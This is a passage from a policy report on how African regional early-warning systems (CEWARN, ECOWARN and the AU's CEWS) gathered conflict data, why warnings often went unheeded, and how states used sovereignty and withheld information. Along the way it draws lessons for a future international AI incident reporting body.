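- The Africa Media Monitor, built with the European Union's research centre, scanned and archived thousands of online news reports every ten minutes.
- The Africa Reporter gathered incident reports from the AU's own field missions and liaison offices.
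- A database of country profiles held slower-moving information, and a forecasting program used it to estimate how vulnerable each country was to conflict.

Analysts used these sources to produce daily news digests, short reports on sudden events and longer early-warning reports. The method called for three scenarios for each situation (no change, worsening and improvement) and options for the AU's response. By the late 2010s analysts had too little time for this and were taking shortcuts.

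The links between the AU and the regional organisations were uneven. In January 2008 they signed a memorandum of understanding, and their early-warning staff began meeting regularly, training together and sharing information through a common online portal. CEWARN shares its findings with the AU's system, according to the Better Evidence Project at George Mason University. But as of 2022, two of the eight regional organisations that the AU recognises, in North Africa and the Sahel-Saharan region, still had no early-warning system. Engel judges cooperation to be strong among technical staff and weaker among policymakers. An AI body that relied on existing regulators would face a similar problem, receiving the most reports from jurisdictions that already had strong reporting duties and few or none from the others.

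Warnings reached governments through the Chairperson of the AU Commission, who heads the organisation's permanent staff. Under Article 12, the Chairperson must use the system's information to advise the Peace and Security Council and recommend a course of action. Article 10 also requires the Chairperson to bring to the Council any matter that, in the Chairperson's opinion, may threaten peace on the continent. This trigger is weak because it depends on one person's judgement. A Chairperson who preferred not to embarrass a government could decide that a threat was not serious enough to raise.

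Once the Chairperson proposes an item, no member state may oppose its inclusion in the Council's provisional agenda. In the Council's closed meetings, a member that is party to the conflict may present its case but must leave before the discussion and decision. The fifteen members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide matters of substance.

For years the analysts had no direct channel to the Council. In March 2013 the Council decided to review the state of peace and security on the continent at least every six months, partly on the basis of updates from CEWS. Engel counts only two meetings held explicitly as such "horizon-scanning" sessions, in May 2016 and December 2019.

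Member states were most cautious about anything that came close to judging how they governed. When the protocol opened the system to research centres and non-governmental organisations, some governments saw civil-society groups as a threat to their regimes. The AU later added a deeper assessment of a country's weaknesses, covering matters such as corruption, youth unemployment and the security forces. It was carried out only at a government's request, by a team the government nominated. Ghana went first, in 2017, and its final report listed corruption and the abuse of public office among the country's problems. By 2021 only Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia had followed, and the pandemic had stalled the Ivorian assessment.

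### Who collects, who sees, who warns and who decides

The table describes the mechanisms as their founders designed them. CEWARN has since changed its network of monitors, and the AU dropped CEWS as a separate unit in a 2021 reorganisation.

| | CEWARN | ECOWARN | CEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Field monitors, supervised by national research institutes | Four zonal offices, with WANEP | The Situation Room, from open sources, AU missions and regional systems |
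| Who may see the data | IGAD officials, government representatives and CEWARN staff; the public sees published reports | The secretariat; the Defence and Security Commission examines the reports | AU staff, and regional organisations through a shared portal |
| Who may issue a warning | CEWARN's analysts, to the national units | The Executive Secretary, to the Mediation and Security Council | The Chairperson of the Commission, to the Peace and Security Council |
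| Who decides on a response | Each government, through its national unit | The Executive Secretary for fact-finding and mediation; the Council for anything larger | The Council; the heads of state for intervention without a government's consent |

None of these mechanisms had to wait for a government to file a report. A monitor could record a raid, and a program could archive a news story, before any ministry had decided what to disclose. African governments exercised most of their control later, over who read the reports and what happened next, whereas a government can usually stop information about AI incidents at the start.

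Outsiders saw little of the underlying data. The CEWARN protocol asks governments to share analyses with civil society "to the greatest extent possible", but lets them withhold material on national security grounds. ACCORD found that civil-society groups complained that they could not see the combined results of data their members had helped to collect. Only CEWARN's managers and analysts and a country's own national unit can now see information on that country.

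The mechanisms also differed in whom they warned. CEWARN alerted officials who could phone a district police chief the same day. This suited cattle raids, but if the government itself was causing the violence, the warning went to the perpetrator. ECOWAS and the AU warned a council of other governments, which could put pressure on the state concerned but whose response would take longer to reach a village. An AI body might need both a quick channel to the engineers and regulators who can fix a fault and another for cases in which a government is protecting the company responsible.

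In ECOWAS and the AU, the council depended heavily on one official for warnings, the Executive Secretary in ECOWAS and the Chairperson in the AU. Both had the legal power to raise an alarm against a member state's wishes, but both owed their appointment to the heads of state, including any whose country they might have to report.

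## Did their warnings lead to action?

Some warnings led to action, but few of these cases are well recorded, and the clearest is also the smallest. ECOWAS and the African Union both acknowledge a gap between warning and response in their own documents.

### Warnings that preceded a response

In April 2010, raiders from Kotido District in north-eastern Uganda stole 40 animals from Rupa parish in Moroto District. According to Farah, CEWARN's field monitor in Moroto radioed the secretary of the district peace committee, who alerted the Ugandan army. Soldiers followed the raiders and recovered all 40, and nobody was killed or injured.

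The monitor saved time by calling someone who could reach the army instead of going through the research institute, the unit in Addis Ababa or a ministry. The call came after the theft, so it was an alarm rather than a forecast. Farah does not say where the story comes from, but has no obvious motive to flatter CEWARN, since Farah calls the mechanism "largely reactive" in the same article. One success does not show how many other calls went unanswered.

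The evidence for the African Union's successes is much thinner. The Institute for Security Studies' *Should the old Continental Early Warning System be restored?* credits the system with timely reports that informed AU interventions in Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2015. The claim is a single sentence in an article sympathetic to restoring the system, and it does not describe what the reports predicted or which decisions they changed. Soldiers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012 and briefly seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2015, so any early warning prevented neither coup. The reports may have helped the AU respond afterwards.

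The Gambia is the most important case. President Yahya Jammeh, in power for 22 years, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. Jammeh conceded the next day but rejected the result on 9 December. Eight days later the ECOWAS heads of state resolved to uphold the result and appointed the presidents of Nigeria and Ghana as mediators. ACCORD's *In Defense of Democracy* describes the pressure behind the talks: soldiers positioned in Senegal, a warship in Gambian waters and air surveillance over the capital, Banjul. Jammeh gave up power in January 2017 without a war and went into exile in Equatorial Guinea.

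Early warning contributed to this mainly before the vote. A fact-finding mission in July 2016 reported that the government was arresting opposition members and denying them equal access to state media. ECOWAS therefore declined to send election observers. It tried instead to send four specialists, including early-warning experts, to strengthen its Banjul office, but the Gambian authorities refused to accredit them. ECOWAS knew the election was dangerous, but ACCORD records that Jammeh's change of mind, which began the crisis, surprised the ECOWAS Commission.

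Arthur and Monnier (2019) write in *Creating the Political Space for Prevention* that ECOWAS drew on ECOWARN's data when it deployed heads of state as mediators. That is plausible, but by then Jammeh had publicly rejected the election result, so governments did not need ECOWARN's analysts to learn of it.

*Back from the Brink* (Brubaker and Druet, 2020), a study of United Nations diplomacy, offers better evidence about what changed Jammeh's mind. Brubaker and Druet met more than 60 people in The Gambia, Senegal and Gabon and had access to internal UN archives. They conclude that the UN's diplomacy benefited from a united ECOWAS whose members were ready to use force. They also credit WANEP, ECOWARN's civil-society partner, with sending about 150 people to observe the voting. These observers and other groups reported results from each polling site, and this second record made the official count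 harder to falsify.

Brubaker and Druet compared The Gambia with Gabon, which also had a disputed presidential election in 2016. Gabon's neighbours in the Economic Community of Central African States had closer ties to the incumbent, Ali Bongo, and the UN had far less freedom to act. Diplomats helped to calm the violence, but Bongo stayed in office despite widespread reports of election tampering. Both crises unfolded in public, so the neighbours' willingness to act explains the different outcomes better than a lack of information does.

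### Warnings that went unanswered

In 2013, ten years after ECOWARN began operating, an evaluation that Arthur and Monnier attribute to Germany's development agency found a significant gap between the system's alerts and any response. ECOWAS accepts the finding in its *Information Collection Form for Departments and Directorates* (2022) and concedes that alerts were not leading effectively to early responses. Neither account gives the number of unanswered alerts, so the size of the gap is unclear.

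A correct forecast can be counted as a success even when the harm still happens. After gunmen attacked a hotel in Bamako, Mali's capital, in November 2015, ECOWAS drew on ECOWARN's analysis to suggest that a similar attack would follow in Burkina Faso. The following January, gunmen attacked a hotel and a café in Ouagadougou and killed about 30 people. Arthur and Monnier list the forecast among the examples that convinced member states of the system's value, but they do not describe what, if anything, Burkina Faso's government did with it.

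The massacre at Turbi, in northern Kenya, came closer to the kind of violence CEWARN was watching for. Mwangi (2006), in *Kenya*, writes that about 1,000 heavily armed raiders attacked the area before dawn on 12 July 2005 and killed at least 53 people, 21 of them primary school children. Nation's *Massacare in Marsabit* reports that the local member of parliament, Bonaya Godana, accused the government of ignoring tips from local leaders. Residents said that the police and army took hours to respond. The death toll is well established, but the evidence of a warning is Godana's claim after the attack, and he was describing local tips, not a CEWARN alert.

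The best-documented case of a correct warning followed by inaction predates the African mechanisms. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and an order to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, which the informant suspected was for their extermination. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters refused permission. Both the cable and the reply survive. The genocide began in April and killed some 800,000 people. According to Amani Africa's *Review of African Unions Peace and Security Architecture* (2026), the lessons of Rwanda were the main influence on the African Union's decision to give itself much wider powers to intervene.

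### Why decision-makers ignore warnings

Gnanguenon (2021), in *Pivoting to African Conflict Prevention?*, compared the AU and ECOWAS systems, using official documents, earlier research and a handful of interviews with officials and civil-society representatives in Abuja, Addis Ababa and Lomé. The study gives three reasons why leaders neglect the reports:

- They prefer sources they already trust, such as confidants, diplomats and intelligence services.
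- They treat discussions of early action as sensitive and keep them secret, while early warning depends on open exchange.
- They are busy with wars that have already started, and a crisis that may never happen comes second.

The secrecy keeps the reports from improving, because leaders complain that the recommendations are generic but seldom tell the analysts what would have been useful. Even a good report can fail to reach decision-makers. At the AU, it had to pass the head of the early-warning unit, the head of the division and the Commissioner for Peace and Security, and Gnanguenon found that reports rarely reached the Peace and Security Council. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the 2021 reorganisation made it harder for reports to get through because it removed the unit head, whose job was to get information to the right people.

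Gnanguenon also found that leaders almost automatically question the method behind an unwelcome analysis and treat the analysis as political interference. The AU never took up Cameroon's conflict risks because putting them on the Council's agenda had political implications, and better software or training would not have changed that.

The study rests on few interviews and does not trace where individual warnings stopped. Its explanation still fits the Gambian case, in which ECOWAS leaders acted on a crisis that was already public and that they had agreed in advance not to tolerate.

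### ECOWAS's national centres

In response to the evaluation, ECOWAS heads of state agreed in July 2014 to set up a centre in every member state, so that responses to early warnings would be coordinated closer to the people who carry them out. The first five were in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Mali, and the target was all 15 members by 2020. ECOWAS later reported that 12 had opened. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have since left the organisation.

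Arthur and Monnier describe how a centre works. It combines ECOWARN's data with information from ministries and civil society, alerts the government and proposes a response. Every month it reports to a board of key ministers and an ECOWAS representative, led by the prime minister. The centre then follows up on what the ministers did. In Côte d'Ivoire it sits in the prime minister's office, so it can call on the health ministry as easily as the police.

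The drawback of this arrangement is that governments appoint the centres' staff. Gnanguenon notes that the centres have replaced the four zonal offices, which answered to ECOWAS. A centre can reach a minister faster than the old office in Monrovia could, but its director will find it harder to report that the minister is causing the problem. ECOWAS reduced this risk by leaving data collection outside the centres. Each week, 77 field monitors from universities and civil society send data to ECOWARN, with seven monitors in Nigeria and five in each of the other countries.

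It is unknown whether the centres have narrowed the gap. ECOWAS publishes how many it has opened, but that number does not measure how they have affected the response to warnings. ECOWAS still lists a better link between warning and response first among the system's objectives.

### The African Union's trigger model

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to consider or take action. ECOWARN's analysts rate each risk by likelihood and impact, so an event they consider likely, with severe consequences, counts as "high". That rating doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, but it would become a trigger if member states agreed that every "high" rating must go before their council within seven days. A stronger version would commit them to a specific step, such as sending a mediator.

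The African Union's Peace and Security Council called for a tool to map risks in August 2025 and repeated the request in December. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state asked for a guideline that "defines triggers, thresholds, and institutionalises response with timelines", according to Amani Africa's *Coordination between AUCTC-APRM-CISSA-AFRIPOL on Continental Early Warning Systems* (2026). The guideline was part of a package of reforms that Kenya's president, William Ruto, had championed, as the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 183* explains. The Council's members discussed a draft "trigger model" informally on 8 July, and their experts examined it on 20 July, according to Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on The African Union Peace And Security Council July 2026* (2026).

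Governments worded their response cautiously. On 12 August, the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1360th Meeting of the PSC* (2026) welcomed the model but tied it to "national ownership and sovereignty". Twelve days later, the Council validated the model, subject to amendments from its members. Its *Communiqué of the 1364th Meeting of the PSC* (2026) calls for "concrete early action triggers" but lists neither the triggers nor the amendments. It asks the AU Commission to finish a protocol on implementation and bring it back to the Council before the launch. It also says that the analytical tools linked to the model must not become an "external monitoring or punitive instrument". An extraordinary summit in Luanda was also due to validate the model.

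Until the AU publishes the thresholds, outsiders cannot judge whether the model will require anyone to act. Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council, expected the model to serve as a "decision-support tool", which suggests it would give advice that the Council could choose not to follow.

Amani Africa doubts that any such device will close the gap, which it calls "fundamentally political rather than technical". It argues that most African crises develop in full public view, and that governments that support prevention in principle become cautious when it concerns a particular country. It would prefer that officials use the powers they already have, and says the Chairperson's right to bring a threat before the Council is among the most neglected.

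The objection is strong, but the Gambian case shows what an advance agreement can add. ECOWAS members had committed in 2001 to reject any attempt to keep power by unconstitutional means. When Jammeh made such an attempt, they did not have to debate whether it was their business, and the ECOWAS Commission issued a joint statement with the AU and the UN the next day. The agreement does not fully explain the outcome, because Jammeh was also isolated in the region and the Gambia's neighbour Senegal was much stronger. A trigger can save time when states are willing to act and force reluctant states to discuss a case openly, but it cannot make them send troops or mediators.

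Binding the secretariat of an AI reporting body would be easier than binding its member governments. A rule could require the secretariat to alert all members within a day if a model's weights are stolen. Each government would remain free to decide what to do next, but none could say it had not known about the theft.

### Why success is hard to measure

If analysts warn of fighting and mediators prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm because no war took place. If everyone ignores the warning and fighting starts, the forecast counts as correct. A mechanism judged on the accuracy of its forecasts would therefore score best when its members did not act on them.

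Successful prevention also tends to be secret. A president is more likely to back down after a private telephone call if nobody publicizes it. Arthur and Monnier note that ECOWAS often cannot document its quiet diplomacy for this reason. Much of the evidence for it therefore comes from the officials who carried it out, and they have reason to remember it favorably.

Even in a public case, several things happen at once, so Brubaker and Druet tried to separate the UN's contribution in The Gambia from those of other actors. They asked what the UN did, how its actions were linked to the outcome, how open the situation was to mediation, and whether the result lasted. This is more careful than crediting whoever was present at the end. But the UN's own political department commissioned the research, and the method depends on what participants chose to tell the interviewers.

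Organisations can measure responses to warnings more easily than prevention. They can record when an alert went out, who received it, what that person decided and how long the decision took. The Moroto raid is a convincing example because each step from the radio call to the recovered animals is known. ECOWAS now has templates for reviewing its actions after a crisis, and indicators for checking what governments did with a warning. If it published the results, the next evaluators could count the unanswered alerts and see where they stopped.

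An AI reporting body could keep the same log and would have another source of evidence. After an alert about a fault in one model, developers elsewhere could test their own models for it. Each time a developer found and repaired the fault before it harmed anyone, the body would have a documented case of a warning that worked, provided the developer was willing to report it.

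## How did states use sovereignty to limit the mechanisms?

A government that disliked a warning about itself could limit the warning's effect in at least six ways. Most relied on a claim to sovereignty, and none required the government to prove the analysts wrong. The table lists each method and how a government might use it against an AI reporting body.

| Move | What the government does | A possible AI equivalent |
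|---|---|---|
| Deny the warning | Insists that nothing is wrong | A ministry says that a developer never lost control of its model |
| Call the matter internal | Admits a problem but refuses outside involvement | A government classifies an incident as a national security matter |
| Send it to another forum | Argues that a different organisation should go first | A government insists on a regional group that is unlikely to act |
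| Keep it off the agenda | Discourages officials or other members from raising it | The head of the secretariat never proposes the incident for discussion |
| Narrow the mandate | Limits in advance what the body may examine, or who may work for it | Members exclude models that companies use only internally |
| Leave | Withdraws, or stops taking part | A state with large AI companies stops sending reports |

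### Denying a warning or calling the matter internal

The clearest evidence that states deny early warnings comes from governments themselves. At its 1073rd meeting, on 6 April, the AU Peace and Security Council (2022) called on member states and regional organisations to address "persistent denials of credible early warning reports". It added that states were preventing early action, including mediation, by invoking sovereignty. The complaint is credible because the Council is made up of fifteen governments, which had little reason to exaggerate their own faults. However, the Council did not name the states responsible.

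Two years later the AU Peace and Security Council (2024) was still concerned about a "persistent culture of denialism". Both times it also asked the AU Commission for a trigger mechanism. Council members had wanted one since a 2018 retreat in Cairo but did not get it until August 2026.

In late 2016, lawyers and teachers in Cameroon's two English-speaking regions went on strike. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why the PSC should discuss Cameroon*, the government first denied that there was a problem and then sent in the army. Its response hardened opinion in both regions, and the protests grew into an armed insurgency.

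Other governments admit a problem but refuse help with it. In 2023 Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, was in a dispute with the general who later overthrew him. Bazoum rejected the Council's offer to mediate, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC agenda*, and the coup followed in July. Nobody can know whether mediation would have saved his government.

A state's refusal can also affect how the Council treats later cases. In 2016 the Council reversed a decision to send peacekeepers to Burundi after the government refused to admit them. The Institute for Security Studies' *After a decade of AU reform, collective African security remains elusive* concludes that the reversal made members wary of approving later missions.

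Governments guard their constitutions and elections most closely. The Institute for Security Studies' *Peace and Security Council Report* noted in 2022 that states had never let the AU discuss political matters they considered internal. It was commenting on that year's Accra declaration on unconstitutional changes of government, whose provisions can be carried out in a state only with that state's approval. More than ten of the heads of state at the related summit had changed their constitutions to extend or remove their term limits.

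### Sending a crisis elsewhere and keeping it off the agenda

African organisations divide their work partly by subsidiarity, the principle that the organisation nearest to a problem should act first. This often makes sense. For example, ECOWAS was better placed than the AU to deal with Yahya Jammeh in The Gambia because its members knew him and had troops next door. Guinea-Bissau's crises also routinely go to regional organisations.

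But a government can exploit subsidiarity when its regional organisation is likely to stay quiet. Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation between the PSC and CPAPS on Early Warning* (2024) describes regional organisations helping their members do this by invoking the principle to keep a looming crisis off the Council's agenda. The AU's protocol leaves room for this argument because each side can interpret its wording in its own favour. As Engel explains, the AU has the primary responsibility for peace in Africa, but its division of labour with regional organisations depends on "comparative advantage" and "the prevailing circumstances".

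In Cameroon's case the nearer organisation was the Economic Community of Central African States, which seldom comments on its members' internal affairs. By 2019 the AU's Council had still not discussed Cameroon, although the conflict had displaced an estimated 437,513 people within the two regions and Nigeria had registered 32,601 refugees.

In May 2019 some members of the United Nations Security Council met informally to discuss the humanitarian crisis in Cameroon. Cameroon's foreign ministry denied reports that the Security Council itself was meeting (Africanews, *Some UN Security Council member states meet on humanitarian crisis*, 2019). It called the event a consultation outside the Council and stressed that the outcome would not bind the government. The ministry had a point about procedure, and it cared because a formal agenda item would have signalled that other governments considered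 the conflict their business.

Under the AU Council's rules, a state cannot veto its own appearance on the agenda, but this helps only after somebody proposes the item. The Institute for Security Studies blames "politics" for Cameroon's absence from the agenda but does not document who discouraged whom. In mid-2026, it still named Cameroon and electoral violence in Tanzania among the obvious crises that the Council had struggled to take up. Cameroon was by then a member of the Council (Institute for Security Studies, 2026).

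The institute also counted the items on the Council's monthly programmes from January 2023 to June 2026. Of 449 items, 56.6% dealt with general themes such as counter-terrorism and 22.9% with particular countries, down from 90% in the Council's first three years. State objections are only one cause of the shift. The Council also fills much of its calendar a year in advance with routine meetings, and its chair favours subjects that matter to the chair's own country.

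Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which all had long-running crises, accounted for 60 of the roughly 103 country items. A Council acting on early warnings would have spent more of its time on countries where large-scale violence had not yet begun.

### Narrowing the mandate

Governments can also decide in advance what a mechanism may examine. In 2012, IGAD adopted a new strategy that extended CEWARN's work from three border areas to the whole territory of every member state and to five domains: economic, environmental, governance, social and security. The strategy went beyond the 2002 protocol, but member states did not amend the protocol, so they took on no new legal duties.

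Scholars doubted that it would work, pointing to a shortage of money and to governments' reluctance to accept warnings about conflicts inside their own borders. ACCORD cites two 2013 articles, by Phillip Apuuli Kasaija and Rania Hassan, as examples of this scepticism.

Governments allowed the expansion but kept control of the people involved. Collection in the five domains began in 2016. By 2021 CEWARN had networks of up to 60 trained reporters from non-governmental organisations in each of seven countries. Forty-five research institutes now contribute analysis. Governments had to approve the organisations that supplied the reporters, which disadvantaged outspoken groups. Civil-society representatives told ACCORD that the vetting encouraged reporters to censor themselves. Researchers in countries with limited academic freedom also had to be careful when they wrote about governance.

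The old protocol still let each government decide how far to involve civil society in its national unit. Kenya and Uganda held regular committee meetings that included civil-society groups, but participation declined in Ethiopia and elsewhere. CEWARN publicly warned of problems such as badly run elections only in general terms and only in regional reports.

The scholars were right that money, as well as politics, limited CEWARN. Tired reporters began to enter inaccurate information, and their organisations expected payment that CEWARN could not afford. One interviewee in the study admitted that the mechanism "bit more than we can chew". It is therefore impossible to tell how good the governance reporting would have been with enough money.

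The founders of an AI body might be similarly tempted. If members could not agree to include capability reports in its founding treaty, the secretariat might add them later through a work plan. Governments could accept the plan but still choose who wrote the reports and who read them.

The African Union went further and let governments decide whether it would assess them at all. Each assessment of a country's vulnerability to conflict was supposed to lead to a mitigation strategy for the weaknesses it found. Ghana, the first volunteer, held consultations in Accra, Tamale and Kumasi and presented its report with the AU in 2018, but Engel notes that nobody ever drafted a detailed strategy. Only two more states had volunteered by 2021. Amani Africa's *Unblocking the obstacles to effective Continental Early Warning System (CEWS)* (2024) described the assessments and strategies as "largely ignored".

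Ghana, the first government to volunteer, was already a very active user of the African Peer Review Mechanism, a voluntary scheme in which African states examine each other's governance. A common weakness of voluntary systems is that they tend to attract governments already used to scrutiny.

Sovereignty was only part of the reason for the failure. The pandemic also interfered, and the AU had no money for the schools and jobs that its findings called for. Governments had little reason to publish their weaknesses if no help would follow.

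### Leaving

On 12 December 2025 Eritrea announced that it was withdrawing from IGAD, which it accused of "becoming a tool against targeted member states, particularly Eritrea" (The Standard, *Eritrea formally withdraws from IGAD*, 2025). Eritrea had suspended its membership in 2007 and rejoined in 2023. IGAD (2025) replied that Eritrea had not taken part in meetings since rejoining. According to The Star's *Eritrea quits regional bloc as tensions rise with Ethiopia* (2025), IGAD also complained that Eritrea had made no "tangible proposals".

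Eritrea's exit changed little in practice, because the country had been absent for most of the previous two decades. But it left while hostile exchanges with Ethiopia were raising fears of renewed fighting, so the region lost a possible meeting place for the two governments when it was most likely to need one.

The exits from ECOWAS were a bigger loss. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers had seized power, announced in January 2024 that they were leaving, and they left a year later. ECOWAS had suspended all three, imposed sanctions on Mali and Niger, and threatened to use force to restore Niger's ousted president, Mohamed Bazoum. The three governments accused ECOWAS of serving foreign powers and now have their own grouping, the Alliance of Sahel States.

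The three governments left ECOWAS over sanctions and the threat of force, not over an analyst's report. But ECOWAS also ran the early-warning network, so they left that too. They had hosted two of the first five national centres. All three are among the ten countries most affected by terrorism, according to the 2026 index that Amani Africa cites. An AI reporting body that could also impose penalties would run a similar risk, since a state that left to escape a penalty would stop sending reports too.

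### The governments' case

Governments have reason to be cautious. The AU's founding treaty protects sovereignty, and its members keep the main responsibility for peace within their borders. Some governments in the Horn of Africa have supported rebels in each other's countries, so a detailed analysis of one state's weak points could help its enemies. Eritrea's complaint about IGAD reflects an extreme version of this fear.

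African governments also worry about powers from outside the continent. The Institute for Security Studies lists the United States, France, Russia, China, Türkiye and Gulf states among those with a growing or shifting military presence in Africa. European and American agencies helped to pay for the AU's early-warning system. If a foreign-funded system finds that a government is weak, that government's officials can reasonably ask who else will read the analysis. The AU Peace and Security Council objected to external interference, foreign troops and mercenaries in the same communiqué that "strongly condemns denialism". The leaders who met in Luanda in August 2026 declared that outside partners should respect sovereignty and African-led solutions, according to Voice of Nigeria's *AU Calls For Action On Conflict Resolution*.

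Publicity can also be a mistake. Amani Africa, often a critic of these governments, recommends that the AU act discreetly in the early stages of a crisis and put the crisis on the Council's agenda only when quiet methods are no longer suitable. A government that asks for privacy may therefore be giving good advice, but outsiders cannot easily tell quiet diplomacy from inaction.

Outsiders often step in when African organisations fail to act, which weakens the argument about foreign interference. Dersso (2026), in *The Luanda AU summit should declare a state of emergency*, argues that leadership on Libya, Sudan and the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has passed to actors outside the continent. Qatar and the United States brokered temporary arrangements in eastern Congo, and the United States and Saudi Arabia mediated ceasefires in Sudan. A government that keeps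 the AU out may therefore end up dealing with the United States or Qatar instead, although ignored warnings are only one possible reason for the AU's decline in these cases.

### Did assurances buy cooperation or silence?

In August 2026 the AU tried to calm these fears. Its Peace and Security Council (2026) promised that its new risk map and the Peer Review Mechanism's new governance warning system would support national efforts, not monitor or punish states from outside. It described both as "intra-African" and rooted in national ownership. It told the AU Commission to consult member states continuously to "dispel any perceptions of external oversight", and urged each state to name a national focal point.

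These assurances combine a promise not to punish states with a promise to consult them. The first leaves analysts free to write what they find, but the second can become a right to edit. The Council asked for "independence of analysis", but also for member states to participate fully in carrying out every aspect of the tools. Its communiqué contains no rule for cases where a government rejects a finding about itself.

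Earlier assurances had mixed results. IGAD persuaded governments to share information through CEWARN by limiting it to cattle raids and similar violence. Each government also needed to know what was happening on the other side of the border. The AU gave governments far more control over its vulnerability assessments, letting them decide whether to have one and who would carry it out, but only three states came forward in about four years.

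Assurances seem to have helped where governments already wanted the information. They did little where a report would expose a government's own conduct, and in those cases governments usually said nothing. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few cases in which funding also ran short.

An AI incident reporting body would probably see the same pattern. A promise not to punish might persuade a government to report a security hole in widely used software, because its own networks would be at risk until everyone fixed theirs. The promise would be less likely to persuade a government to report that its security service had lost control of a model.

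Ethiopia was an early test for the AU. Heavy fighting broke out in August between federal forces and forces from the northern region of Tigray, where an AU-brokered agreement had ended a war in 2022. The AU had expressed concern about rising tensions as early as March 2025. In a commentary published by allAfrica as *Somalia* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the AU in September to engage more with both sides and to call for the mission monitoring the agreement to report publicly on violations and abuses against civilians. Those reports would have to cover the conduct of Ethiopia's own army, and Ethiopia is a member of the Council that gave the assurances.

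## What happened when states withheld information?

A government can avoid having to dispute a warning by withholding the facts behind it. The CEWARN protocol explicitly lets IGAD's members restrict access to information on national security grounds. Much of what conflict analysts want to know, such as where troops are moving or who is arming a militia, is also a security matter, so a government can stretch the exception to cover the most useful data.

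IGAD has little power to challenge a government that withholds information. Its founding agreement commits members to non-interference in each other's internal affairs (IGAD, 1996). Ministers who fail to reach consensus may decide by a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, but the heads of state, who have the final say, decide only by consensus, so any of them could block a decision against their own government. The agreement bars members from speaking and voting if they fall two years behind on their payments, but it sets no similar penalty for withholding information.

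### Withholding through the national units

A government can also withhold information without citing national security. CEWARN works in each country through a unit inside a ministry, and officials there can leave things out. Uganda's unit sits in the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which also oversees the police. If police officers caused a clash, officials from their own ministry would help decide what the Ugandan government told CEWARN about it. CSVR, a South African research organisation, notes that the protocol tasks CEWARN with verifying what the units send. Verification can catch a false report, but it does not help when a unit sends nothing.

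Some units contributed little because they barely functioned. ACLED, which compiles data on political violence, says in its profile *conflict early warning and response mechanism* that CEWARN established units in all member states. The study that ACCORD cites found only three working units in 2013. Both can be right, since a government can appoint a head of unit and do nothing more.

Even active units have to be renewed over time. Uganda's unit dates to September 2003, according to CEWERU Uganda's *About National Conflict Early Warning and Response Unit (CEWERU) of Uganda*. Sixteen years later, it held a two-day meeting in Kampala to re-form its steering committee and bring in new participants, because its work now covered the whole country. When a unit stops reporting, analysts in Addis Ababa cannot easily tell whether it is short of staff or unwilling to share information.

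### The research institutes' limited access

In CEWARN's early years, field monitors reported to research institutes, so the institutes saw the data before governments did, according to ReliefWeb. The 2012 strategy changed this. Analysts at the CEWARN Unit and in the national units now check the data, and the institutes mainly contribute quarterly reports on their specialisms, such as the economy or the environment. CEWARN has enlisted 45 institutes in seven countries, all of them government-approved universities and think tanks.

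The national units are supposed to give these institutes selective access to CEWARN's data. In practice, ACCORD found that governments control access tightly because the information concerns security. An environmental institute might know that the wells in a district have dried up, but not whether CEWARN has recorded fights around them. Connecting dry wells to fighting is a large part of what CEWARN needs from outside researchers.

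Restricted access also makes it harder to check on governments. In a call for partners, CEWARN expected the institutes to monitor early responses as well as collect data and do research. A researcher can't judge whether a ministry responded in time without knowing what was in the warning and when it arrived.

Kenya was more open, letting civil-society groups contribute to the analysis and influence the national committee's agenda even if they were not official research partners. Other governments considered this too sensitive.

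The institutes faced funding and staffing problems as well as secrecy. CEWARN used to pay them but now expects governments or donors to do so, and many lack the staff to cover a whole country every quarter. ACCORD's interviews show that the arrangement damaged trust, but not how much better the reports would have been with full access. IGAD describes CEWARN as ensuring transparency between governments and civil society, but some civil-society representatives believe that CEWARN uses them to gather information for states, which gives their groups a reason to withhold information too.

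### The African Union's open-source rule

In the 1990s the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, planned an early-warning network that would rely on member governments as key focal points. In a 1999 report, more than five years after setting up its conflict mechanism, it admitted that its decision-making body still lacked enough information to predict conflicts. Hutton (2010), in *Regional Security, Early Warning and Intelligence Cooperation in Africa*, adds that experts discussed two sets of conflict indicators in 1998 but the organisation's governing bodies adopted neither.

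The government experts who met at Kempton Park in December 2006 decided instead that analysts in the Continental Early Warning System (CEWS) would use only open sources and leave secret intelligence to a separate committee of security services. They defined open sources broadly to include reports from the AU's own field missions, the United Nations, the media, universities and non-governmental organisations. Governments and regional organisations could also contribute, but the analysts did not have to wait for them.

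The method had four steps:

1. Software collected the news. The Africa Media Monitor archived online reports around the clock, a second program placed live news on a map, and a third searched the archive for trends. The analysts also subscribed to services such as Reuters and Oxford Analytica.
2. Analysts compared events with a list of indicators. The AU had derived these by reversing commitments that its members had already made. Governments had signed a pact against aggression, for example, so border skirmishes and preparations for an insurgency in a neighbouring country became warning signs.
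3. If enough indicators matched, analysts assessed the conflict in depth, examining who was involved, what they wanted, and what was driving or restraining the violence.
4. If the assessment found a potential for violence, analysts monitored the situation and reported to decision-makers.

Governments could hardly object to indicators based on their own promises. The list also spared the AU from ranking countries by how prone they were to conflict, which members would have resisted. Jakkie Cilliers, a South African security analyst whom Hutton quotes, thought automation would also make it harder for a government to accuse the staff of singling it out, because software would raise the alarm according to agreed indicators. In theory, the staff would then have to alert the AU Commission, and possibly the Peace and Security Council.

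The rule made warnings easier to share, because a report based on published material contains no state secrets. Analysts in Addis Ababa can send it to colleagues in Abuja, or to an aid agency preparing for refugees, without asking a government's permission.

### What media monitoring misses

Software can collect thousands of news stories about a capital city and none about a district where no journalist works. It would probably have missed the 2010 Moroto cattle raid or found it too late to help. A CEWARN field monitor reported that raid by radio.

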